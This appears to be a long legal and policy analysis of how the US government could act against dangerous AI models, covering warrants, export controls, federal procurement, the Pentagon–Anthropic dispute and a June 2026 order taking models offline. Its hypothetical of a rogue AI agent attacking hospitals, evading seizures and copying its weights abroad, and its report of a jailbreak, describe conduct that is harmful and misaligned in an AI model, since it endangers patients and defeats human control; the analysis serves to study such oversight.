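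The FBI used such a warrant in August 2023 against Qakbot, a network of infected computers that ransomware gangs paid to use. It found more than 700,000 infected machines, over 200,000 of them in the United States. Agents redirected the network's traffic through FBI servers and used them to make the infected machines download a program that uninstalled Qakbot. The government also seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. The program did not remove other malicious software already installed through Qakbot, and by December Microsoft had found criminals spreading a new version.

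The FBI could do the same against an AI agent that left an identical program on every victim's computer. If the agent wrote different code for each victim, the code would be harder to remove, because the FBI would have to test a removal tool against each version before running it on, say, a hospital's equipment.

Prosecutors can also get warrants to seize the domain names and servers that attackers use. For a domain ending in .com, the FBI serves the warrant on the American company that manages .com domains, and traffic to the seized domain then goes to a server the FBI chooses. This works well if the hostile software always contacts the same few domains, but an AI agent could get around a seizure by registering new ones or passing instructions through an ordinary email service.

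All these warrants require evidence of a crime, which could be hard to show if no person planned the attack. The main federal hacking law punishes people who act intentionally, so if a developer admitted that its model was attacking hospitals on its own, a careful judge might ask who had committed the crime. But prosecutors need only probable cause, and in the first hours of an attack they could seldom rule out a human attacker. The developer could also let the FBI search its systems without a warrant.

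### Military and private operations abroad

An American judge's warrant does not bind a hosting company in another country, but the military can sometimes act there. In 2018 Congress allowed Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network defense force, to disrupt cyberattack campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. Presidents also claim some authority to act abroad as commander in chief. In fall 2020 Cyber Command reportedly sent commands that made computers infected by TrickBot, another criminal network, stop contacting its operators, but the operators soon began to recover control.

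President Trump added another option on August 12, 2026, in the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). According to Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026), vetted American contractors will be able to spy on foreign criminal groups and attack their systems under government control. The Justice and Homeland Security departments will run the program. The memorandum covers foreign groups that are not governments, as Baker McKenzie's *United States president authorizes private sector cyber operations program* (2026) explains, so officials would have to decide that such a group was behind an AI agent before using the program.

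Identifying the attacker could take a long time. Few organizations can reliably identify the people behind cybercrime, according to Nick Carr, who has led Microsoft's work on ransomware intelligence (Coker, 2026, *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*). Investigators often recognize a gang by its habits and favorite tools, but an AI agent might have neither, or might copy those of a known gang.

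### The 2015 information-sharing law

Companies will probably see an AI-driven attack before the government does. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 does not require them to share signs of a cyber threat. When they do share them with the government or one another, the law protects them from liability, including under antitrust law, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

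The federal cyber information-sharing law expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress took about six weeks to restore it. It has since lapsed once more, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reported the latest extension in September. It lasts until December 11, 2026, when most of the Defense Production Act also expires.

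Congress had not renewed the information sharing law by December 5. The House version of the annual defense bill would extend it for ten years, but the Senate version would not, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law, wants Congress to add limits on government pressure over online speech. Thirty-five business groups argued in a letter to Congress that AI has made the law more urgent by shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack.

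A third lapse would probably do less harm than that letter suggests. Michael Daniel, who heads an association of companies that share threat data, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change under the short-term extensions, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. That could matter in an AI attack, because a young AI developer is less likely than a bank to have shared threat data before. Daniel also wants Congress to update the law's definitions for AI, although he thinks the existing ones could cover much of what companies would need to share.

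### The first day of an attack on hospitals

Suppose someone steals the passwords to 40 business accounts at three American cloud providers and uses the accounts to run copies of an open-weight model. The copies work together as one agent, which breaks into hospital networks and locks patients' records. The model's developer cannot cut off the copies, because they don't run on its servers. Such an attack is plausible. In November 2026 Infosecurity Magazine reported that an AI agent with disabled safeguards had carried out a two-week attack on a European telecom company.

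At 2 a.m. on a Monday, two hospitals in Ohio lose access to their records. They call the FBI and a private security firm. No rule yet requires them to tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

By 4 a.m., nine more hospitals in six other states have the same problem. PPD-41 requires agencies to alert one another, so the FBI contacts CISA and the Department of Health and Human Services, and they set up a coordination group. The president can order these officials to cooperate but cannot order the hospitals to do so.

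At 5:30 the FBI traces the attack to the three cloud providers. It can require them to preserve their records for 90 days without asking a judge, but it would need a warrant to make them hand over the contents of the accounts. Federal law lets a provider disclose the contents voluntarily if it believes someone may die, and all three agree to do so.

Two of the providers suspend the stolen accounts at 6:15, also voluntarily. Their terms of service allow it, and the accounts' real owners want the intruder out. The third provider hesitates because one of its stolen accounts also runs an ambulance company's dispatch system.

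Prosecutors telephone a magistrate judge at 7:00 and ask for a warrant to seize the agent's software and the rented machines running it, but not the dispatch system. Rule 41 allows the seizure of property that someone has used to commit a crime. The judge signs at 8:30, and the third provider shuts the agent out at 9:00. The agent has had almost three hours longer there than at the other two providers, plenty of time to send a copy of the weights abroad.

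CISA issues an emergency directive at 10:00, giving civilian agencies until midnight to fix the software flaw that let the agent in. The Department of Veterans Affairs has to comply at its roughly 170 medical centers. A private hospital across the street from one of them receives the same instructions only as a recommendation. At noon the homeland security secretary declares a significant incident, which frees up money to send more experts to the hospitals.

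At 3 p.m. the agent reappears on rented servers in a friendly country. The FBI asks the police there for help, but they may need permission from a local judge. The president could order Cyber Command to disable the servers at once. But the servers belong to an innocent company and other customers use them, and nobody knows whether the attacker is a government, a gang or one person. Unless patients were dying, most presidents would probably wait for the police.

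By Tuesday morning the FBI has a second warrant, which lets it remove the agent's program from infected hospital computers. Testing the removal tool could take days, longer than getting the warrant signed. Some hospitals might therefore do better to let a security firm clean their machines, which requires only the hospital's consent.

### Copies that have not attacked anyone

The warrants would cover the copies that took part in the attack, but Case 3 also includes everyone else who has downloaded the model. If 50,000 people downloaded it legally, the government has no probable cause to search their computers, and Rule 41 does not let the FBI delete the files. A judge would have little basis for letting the government seize a website that offers a lawful download, and the website's operator could raise a free speech defense. Cyber Command could destroy copies on particular foreign servers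 if it found them, but it could not reach a copy on a disconnected hard drive.

Qakbot's operators took about four months to return after losing their network, but a second attacker with a copy of the model would need only new accounts to run it on and could start the same day.

The government could still make later attacks less damaging. Cloud providers could tell one another how to recognize a customer who is using the model to break into networks. The software vulnerability clearinghouse in Trump's June 2026 executive order might help companies fix flaws before an agent found them. Hospitals would benefit more slowly than most, because many of their scanners and monitors run on old software that only the manufacturer can update.

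## Export controls on chips and model weights, 2018 to early 2026

Export-control law lets officials forbid something that a company wants to keep doing. The Commerce Department can send a single company a letter requiring a license to send a particular chip or model to foreigners, and the company must comply as soon as it receives the letter. Officials have used such letters to stop billions of dollars of chip sales. But the law covers only what reaches foreigners, so an all-American team could keep training a dangerous model in the United States.

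### A permanent power with few procedural limits

The main U.S. export-control statute lapsed in 2001, and until 2018 presidents kept its regulations in force by renewing an IEEPA emergency every year. Congress ended that arrangement with the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which became law on August 13, 2018. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) describes the act as the permanent authority for the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers.

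The act directs the president to control exports of items under American jurisdiction, and it does not require an emergency or a foreign threat. The president must use this power to further ten policy objectives, including keeping American companies competitive, but the objectives are so broad that a president could claim almost any security order serves them.

The U.S. Code also exempts nearly everything BIS does under the act from the general law on agency procedure, so BIS can issue a rule without first inviting public comment. In November 2026, BIS filed a long rule on chips and data centers on a Monday, and it took effect that Thursday. The exemption also bars claims under that law that BIS acted arbitrarily, like the one TikTok made in 2020. The president has to notify two congressional committees before amending the regulations, but a letter to one company doesn't amend them.

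### What counts as an export

An "item" can be a physical product (such as an AI chip), software (such as the program that runs a training job) or technology. "Technology" means information necessary to develop, produce or use something the regulations cover, such as an engineer's notes on how to manufacture an advanced chip.

An "export" usually means sending an item out of the country, so a developer exports its weights when it copies them to a server in Japan. The Institute for Law & AI notes that posting non-public data on the internet can also count.

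A "release" happens when a foreign person inspects an item closely enough to learn the technology or source code in it, or when someone explains that technology or code to them. BIS treats a release inside the United States as a "deemed export" to whichever country most recently made that person a citizen or permanent resident. Suppose a company in San Francisco hires an engineer on a work visa who was born in India and later became a Canadian citizen. Showing her controlled source code counts as an export to Canada. Once she has a green card, she is no longer a foreign person, and the company can show her the code without a license.

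According to the Harvard Law Review, BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is having potential access to it. Walking past a screen of code probably doesn't count as one. The rule on deemed exports also leaves out object code, so a foreigner in California can usually run a finished program without anyone needing a license.

### The control list, end uses and "is informed" letters

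BIS keeps a list of more than 3,000 controlled items, including advanced AI chips and one narrow kind of AI software, used to train neural networks to analyze aerial and satellite images. Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the item and its destination.

An item that is not on the list can still need a license because of how someone will use it. Exporters need a license if they know, or have reason to suspect, that an item will help make missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or will be put to some military uses. The regulations also restrict what Americans may do to "support" such projects, even if they supply no item.

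These end-use rules normally depend on what the exporter knows. An "is informed" letter removes any doubt about that knowledge, because in it BIS tells the company that the risk exists. The letter names the items and the destinations or customers, and the license requirement begins when the company receives the letter. The company can apply for a license, but a 1995 executive order gives the agencies up to 90 days to decide or send the case to the president. A company that ships without one risks the same criminal penalties as under IEEPA, and so do its executives. BIS does not publish the letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that BIS has sent them fairly regularly to chip companies, often before announcing a broader public rule.

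ECRA offers another way to control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Under section 4817 of the U.S. Code, the commerce secretary can impose interim controls on such a technology, "such as by informing a person that a license is required". But the section covers only technology that officials have identified through an interagency process, which must include a period for public comment. It is unclear whether officials can send a letter imposing a license requirement before that process is complete. The government could argue that interim controls would be pointless if it had to wait, while a company could argue that officials must at least identify the technology first.

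Section 4817 also bars controls on anything that IEEPA exempts, including informational materials. The Harvard Law Review describes that exemption as a limit that the export regulations lack. This is true of controls under ECRA's general power, but not of those under section 4817. A company whose weights were the subject of such a letter could therefore argue, as it would under IEEPA, that the weights are exempt as informational materials.

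### What the chip letters stopped and what they cost

On August 26, 2022, BIS told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to sell certain chips to China and Russia, effective immediately, because of the risk of military use. The letter covered the A100, then the standard chip for training AI, and its successor, the H100. Nvidia warned investors that it might lose about $400 million in sales that quarter. The requirement could also have disrupted the H100's development, some of which took place in China, but within days the government allowed that work to continue. BIS published a general rule on advanced chips six weeks later, on October 7.

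Nvidia then designed two slower chips, the A800 and H800, that it could sell to China without a license. In October 2023, BIS announced a rule restricting those too. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip to get around a limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The rule gave exporters about a month to prepare, but the government told Nvidia after six days that the main restrictions already applied to it. Nvidia expected little immediate loss, because customers elsewhere wanted all the chips it could make.

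The 2025 letters were more expensive. In April, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license for the H20, another chip it had designed for China. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips and parts it could no longer use, and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter. In July, officials said they would grant licenses after all, and in August Trump announced that the government would take 15 percent of the revenue from those sales.

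In late May 2025, BIS sent letters restricting sales to China to the main suppliers of chip-design software, including Synopsys and Cadence. Synopsys stopped sales and services in China and withdrew its financial forecasts. The government lifted the restrictions in early July as part of a trade deal with China. These restrictions are a closer precedent for AI models, because customers for chip-design software depend on the suppliers for updates and support.

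The letters worked quickly, and the companies obeyed them without going to court. But officials gave up some restrictions in return for money or trade concessions, which makes it harder to believe that each was essential to national security. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) went further and replaced a presumption against selling China the H200, a chip more powerful than the H20, with case-by-case review. An AI company fighting a letter could point to this history, although judges seldom second-guess the government about foreign threats.

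### The rule on model weights that never took effect

In its last days in office, the Biden administration added model weights to the control list. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created an entry, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold Biden had used for his reporting requirement. Sending such weights to most of the world would have required a license, with an exception for companies based in the United States or close allies.

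The rule did not cover published weights. It also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model, since a foreign government would gain little by obtaining them. As open-weight models improved, the rule would have covered fewer closed models.

BIS classified weights as technology, not software. The deemed-export rule covers technology but not object code, so a developer may need a license to let a foreign engineer in its own office copy the weights. It may not need one if weights are more like object code, as Mark and Scher argue in a different context.

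Companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until May 15, 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. This was almost four months after Trump returned to office, not immediately, as Rozenshtein writes. The announcement did not repeal the rule, but BIS stopped enforcing it. The entry for model weights stayed in the regulations until the rule of November 19, 2026 removed it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

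Frontier model weights have no entry of their own on the control list as of December 2026. A president who wanted to keep a dangerous model's weights in the country would need to send the developer a letter or have the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) write a new entry, which it could do within days.

### The gap over remote use

A foreigner who cannot buy a chip or download a model may still be able to use it over the internet. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that its regulations did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. It also held that a company exports nothing when foreigners use software on its American servers, as long as they can't download the software and don't receive any code or controlled technology, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

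On January 12, 2026, the House passed the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would add "remote access" to the activities that ECRA covers. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item over a network, from somewhere other than the item's location, if the commerce secretary determines that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

Supporters of the bill talked mostly about Chinese companies renting chips. One, Representative Michael Baumgartner, told the House that it covered people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The text the House passed is not limited to those countries. It would cover a user in Paris, and a French student in New York who used a model on a server in Virginia. The government would still have to show that a person who only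 exchanges messages with a model has access to an "item", but its argument would be much stronger than it is now.

The bill passed by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and went to the Senate Banking Committee. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced a companion bill in December 2025. No Senate vote on either bill had been reported by December 5, 2026, and both will expire when this Congress ends in January. *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) reports that two House members introduced a weaker bill in June, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse.

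The debate over the bill may hurt the government in court. The bill's sponsor, Representative Mike Lawler, said that existing controls "do not apply to remote access of items", and a company fighting an order over a hosted model would quote him. But a judge might give his statement little weight, because a statement from 2026 is poor evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

BIS narrowed the gap without waiting for the Senate. Under the November 2026 rule, an exporter needs a license for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The threshold for a large amount is equivalent to about 760 H100 chips. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. The rule controls chips rather than the use of models, and because it depends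 on an export, it does not appear to cover chips that have never left the United States.

### What a letter would do in the three cases

Suppose 60 people are working on the training run in case 1, and 20 of them are foreigners without green cards. BIS sends the developer a letter requiring a license to release the weights or the training code to any foreign person. If the letter is valid, the company has to lock out those 20 people the same day, and it can't copy new checkpoints to a data center in Norway. The other 40 can continue the run in Virginia.

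The lockout might even make the model more dangerous for a while. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights could exclude some of the researchers a company needs to fix the problem. BIS could use this as leverage by offering to license the foreign engineers if the company pauses the run until the repair is finished. The company could refuse and continue the run with its American staff.

To stop the Americans, the government would have to use its controls on Americans' own activities. ECRA limits these controls to activities relating to "specific" weapons, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. If the early model had shown that it could help design a pathogen, officials might claim that further training supported biological weapons. The claim would be weak unless they could identify an actual weapons project, because almost any powerful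 general-purpose model might help someone with such a project.

In case 2, a control on the weights would not affect ordinary users, because the weights stay on the company's servers. To affect them, a letter would have to treat foreigners' use of the model as an export, as the June 2026 letter to Anthropic tried to do. Even then, Americans would lose access only if the company could not tell them apart from foreigners.

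BIS's authority in case 3 depends on whether the weights have been published. Before an American developer posts its weights, BIS could require a license for the release, although the developer could object that this was a prior restraint. Once the weights are posted, the exemption for published material generally applies. BIS wrote that exemption and could narrow it quickly, but a new rule would not retrieve copies already made, and it would invite the First Amendment challenge that the exemption now avoids.

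BIS might still act against people who help others use the model. The Institute for Law & AI notes an argument that providing access to a model can count as illegal "support" for a weapons project. BIS could send a cloud company a letter warning it not to run the model for a group that officials suspect of making a pathogen. If the model came from a Chinese developer, export controls would not apply to an American downloading it, because the download would be an import.

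## Federal purchasing power and the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The federal government can refuse to buy a company's AI without showing that the company broke any law. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on military use of its models, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Agencies began removing its models the same day, but private customers could keep using them. Two courts have since disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully.

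### Contract terms, cancellation and debarment

An agency can write safety conditions into a contract, such as access for its own testers or prompt notice of dangerous behavior, and a developer that wants the business has to accept them. A president can also set terms for all federal contractors under a 1949 purchasing law, if the terms make purchasing more economical and efficient. Courts have let presidents use that law to bar contractors from job discrimination, but several blocked President Biden from using it to require COVID-19 vaccines for contractors' employees. Courts would probably uphold a rule that officials must be able to test any model the government buys, while a rule that the seller must stop training its next model would be more like the vaccine requirement that several of them blocked.

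Most federal contracts let the government cancel "for convenience", meaning whenever cancellation serves its interests. The government then pays for finished work and the reasonable costs of ending the work, but not for the profit the company expected on the unfinished part.

Debarment goes further by shutting a company out of new contracts across the executive branch, generally for up to three years. The usual grounds are fraud, other dishonesty or a serious failure to perform, and the company gets 30 days to respond. Officials can suspend a company immediately while they investigate. Under the purchasing rules, they may debar or suspend a company to protect the government but not to punish the company. A developer could expect a suspension for hiding alarming test results from an agency buying its model, but should not expect one for openly turning down a contract term.

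### The two exclusion statutes

Congress has also passed two laws for keeping untrustworthy technology out of government systems.

The older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (*Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*), grew out of a 2010 worry about foreign sabotage of military computers. It lets the secretary of defense or the head of a military service exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems and make contractors exclude it from their work on those systems. They can do this only if there is a risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system.

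The secretary must first consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The secretary must also tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures the department considered. The statute gives the supplier no right to respond beforehand. The Pentagon's own rule, *Determination and notification*, still requires a joint recommendation from two senior officials, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, although Congress removed that step from the statute in 2024.

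The newer law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Any agency head can use it, and it covers most information technology that agencies buy. It defines supply chain risk as sabotage or manipulation by "any person", so the supplier need not be an adversary. It requires the same two findings and limits each exclusion to a particular purchase or class of purchases. Normally the agency must notify the supplier and give it 30 days to reply. If national security urgently requires action, the agency can exclude the supplier first and hear its objections afterwards. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review the decision.

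Neither statute lets the government control sales to private customers for private purposes.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute that followed.

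Anthropic had loosened its usage policy for the military to allow, for example, offensive cyber operations, but it still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or enforce these restrictions through the software.

In fall 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put similar language in every AI contract. Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

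Hegseth raised the Defense Production Act at a February 24 meeting, where he also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not accept the Pentagon's terms by 5 p.m. on February 27. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

The Pentagon argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the company might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He said the company's leaders had told officials in December that they would have to call Anthropic in real time to get an exception to a restriction. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a particular operation.

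Anthropic answered that it could not reach a model once the military had installed it. A deployed model does not change, and the Pentagon tests each new one before using it. Amodei had also confirmed that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

### The president's instruction and the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that every agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months to stop, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not cooperate. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation on X and said that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

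The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude that day, and the General Services Administration suspended access to it through a platform that serves many agencies. On Saturday the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to use Claude. The Treasury and Veterans Affairs departments followed within days. The agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders.

The legal paperwork came later. Michael finished a four-page memo on March 2, and Hegseth signed designations under both statutes the next day. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about their contract talks: "I think we are very close here."

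### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the D.C. Circuit handles challenges under section 4713 and a federal court in San Francisco could hear its other claims.

Twenty-seven days after the posts, on March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked Trump's instruction, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. Its order concerned Hegseth's decision that buying from Anthropic endangered national security (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's AI supply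 during a war.

In her final ruling on August 27, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael had complained in his memo of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond. The company could then have corrected the mistake about remote access, which the government's lawyers no longer defended. She ruled that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk and that Hegseth had no authority to impose his wider boycott.

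On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation, two to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk.

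The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" explains part of the conflict. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reported that the government had stressed that the two designations were separate actions. Lin also reviewed the posts, which contained the most openly hostile language. But both courts considered whether the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its speech, and their answers are hard to reconcile.

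On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch since 2018. No decision on the request had been reported by December 5. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon. Lin's ruling, which was still in effect when the appeals court decided its case, blocks the government-wide ban and the boycott.

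### Choosing a supplier or punishing a critic

In *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*, Metz and Jenkins report that Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute called the government's actions a threat to free speech that went well beyond a contract dispute. If officials can blacklist a company for publicly explaining why it refused a contract term, other companies will keep quiet. At a hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether canceling a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

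The Pentagon's supporters reply that a buyer can choose its suppliers. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, agrees that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. A commander does have good reason to avoid software whose maker might object to a mission.

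That reply justifies canceling the contract, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could pick another vendor. It is a much weaker justification for telling a defense contractor that it can't use Claude to write advertisements. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that the First Amendment protects government contractors from losing work because of their speech, although courts must also consider the government's needs as a buyer. Lin thought Hegseth and Trump had gone beyond what a buyer does and would lose even under the more lenient test for buyers.

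Test logs showing that a model had sabotaged a customer's files would give the government a much stronger defense than the Michael memo did. Officials would weaken that defense if they also attacked the company's politics on social media.

### How much federal business is worth to a large lab

In February 2026 Anthropic reported revenue at an annual rate of $14 billion. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.7 percent of that. Civilian agencies added little directly, because Anthropic had offered them Claude for $1. Sales through other contractors would raise the federal share, perhaps to a few percent. OpenAI and Google signed Pentagon agreements with the same $200 million ceiling in 2025, so direct military sales are probably a small part of their AI revenue too.

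The indirect losses could be much larger. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients and cut its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the agreement's maximum annual value and about 14 percent of the February revenue rate. Anthropic wanted an injunction, so it had an incentive to emphasize the damage. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the spring, but by then Lin had blocked most of the measures.

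### How an exclusion spreads to contractors and cloud providers

A lawful exclusion is limited to a contractor's work for the government. If an aircraft manufacturer builds a targeting system for the Air Force, the Pentagon can require it to leave Claude out. Under the rules for section 3252, the restriction does not cover equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to its government work, so the manufacturer's accountants could still use Claude.

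In practice, some companies will drop an excluded supplier entirely, because it is harder to keep it out of only their government work. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the government's actions. One partner with a multimillion-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons.

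Hegseth's post would have had much larger effects if companies had taken it literally. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the Pentagon and sell access to Claude. Anthropic also depends on outside cloud companies for computing power to train and run its models. If those companies had cut it off, Claude would have gone offline for most users and training would have largely stopped, without the government ordering either. That is the closest federal purchasing power could come to a shutdown, but Lin found it unlawful. In March, all three companies said they would keep offering Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

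### Using the lever in a safety crisis

In case 2, a president can protect the government's own computers quickly. Agencies started blocking Claude within hours of a social media post, and an agency that discovers a dangerous flaw can usually stop using a product without invoking either exclusion statute. Section 4713 is useful if the government also needs contractors to remove the model from systems they run for it. However, the statute may not cover a model that sabotages systems on its own, because its definition refers to sabotage by a "person". The D.C. Circuit majority's concern about reliability would help the government. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas worried at the May argument that the model was "still unpredictable".

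None of this would cut off public access to the model, but the export-control order that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic in June did so within hours.

In case 1, the model is not for sale, so the government cannot apply pressure by refusing to buy it. It could threaten to stop buying the developer's other models, but a company that expects the new one to earn billions would probably give up $100 million a year in government sales to finish it. A contract signed in advance would help more. To sell to the government, a developer might agree to report dangerous test results within a day and pause training while officials examined them. If it broke the agreement, the government could cancel the contract and seek damages, but a court might not order the company to stop training.

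In case 3, agencies could ban the open-weight model from their computers and from contractors' government work. But there might be no supplier to pressure, and everyone else could keep running their copies.

Cutting off a developer can also deprive the government of help it needs. On April 17, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, Anthropic's new model for finding software flaws. Seven weeks earlier, Trump had said the government would never do business with the company again. In a crisis involving an Anthropic model, the government would need the employees of a company it had just blacklisted, because they would be best able to explain the model's behavior.

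The February dispute may also make AI developers slower to warn the government about weaknesses in their products. Anthropic had told its largest military customer that its product was not reliable enough for a particular use, which is information a government should want.

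## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter that led the company to take its two newest models offline worldwide within five hours. No other government order has forced a frontier model out of public use. Commerce had used such letters to stop chip sales to China, but had never applied one to a model that customers use over the internet. The models came back on July 1 after private negotiations, and no court decided whether the order was lawful.

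### Three days from launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small group of trusted organizations that use it to defend software. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests related to hacking. Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

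That week, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) and told Anthropic. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on a call with White House officials about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

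On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. At 1 p.m. Eastern time, according to an Anthropic source, they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not meet that deadline. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

### Why a ban on foreigners became a shutdown for everyone

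Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a license before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of the models to any country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It did not forbid Americans to use the models. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

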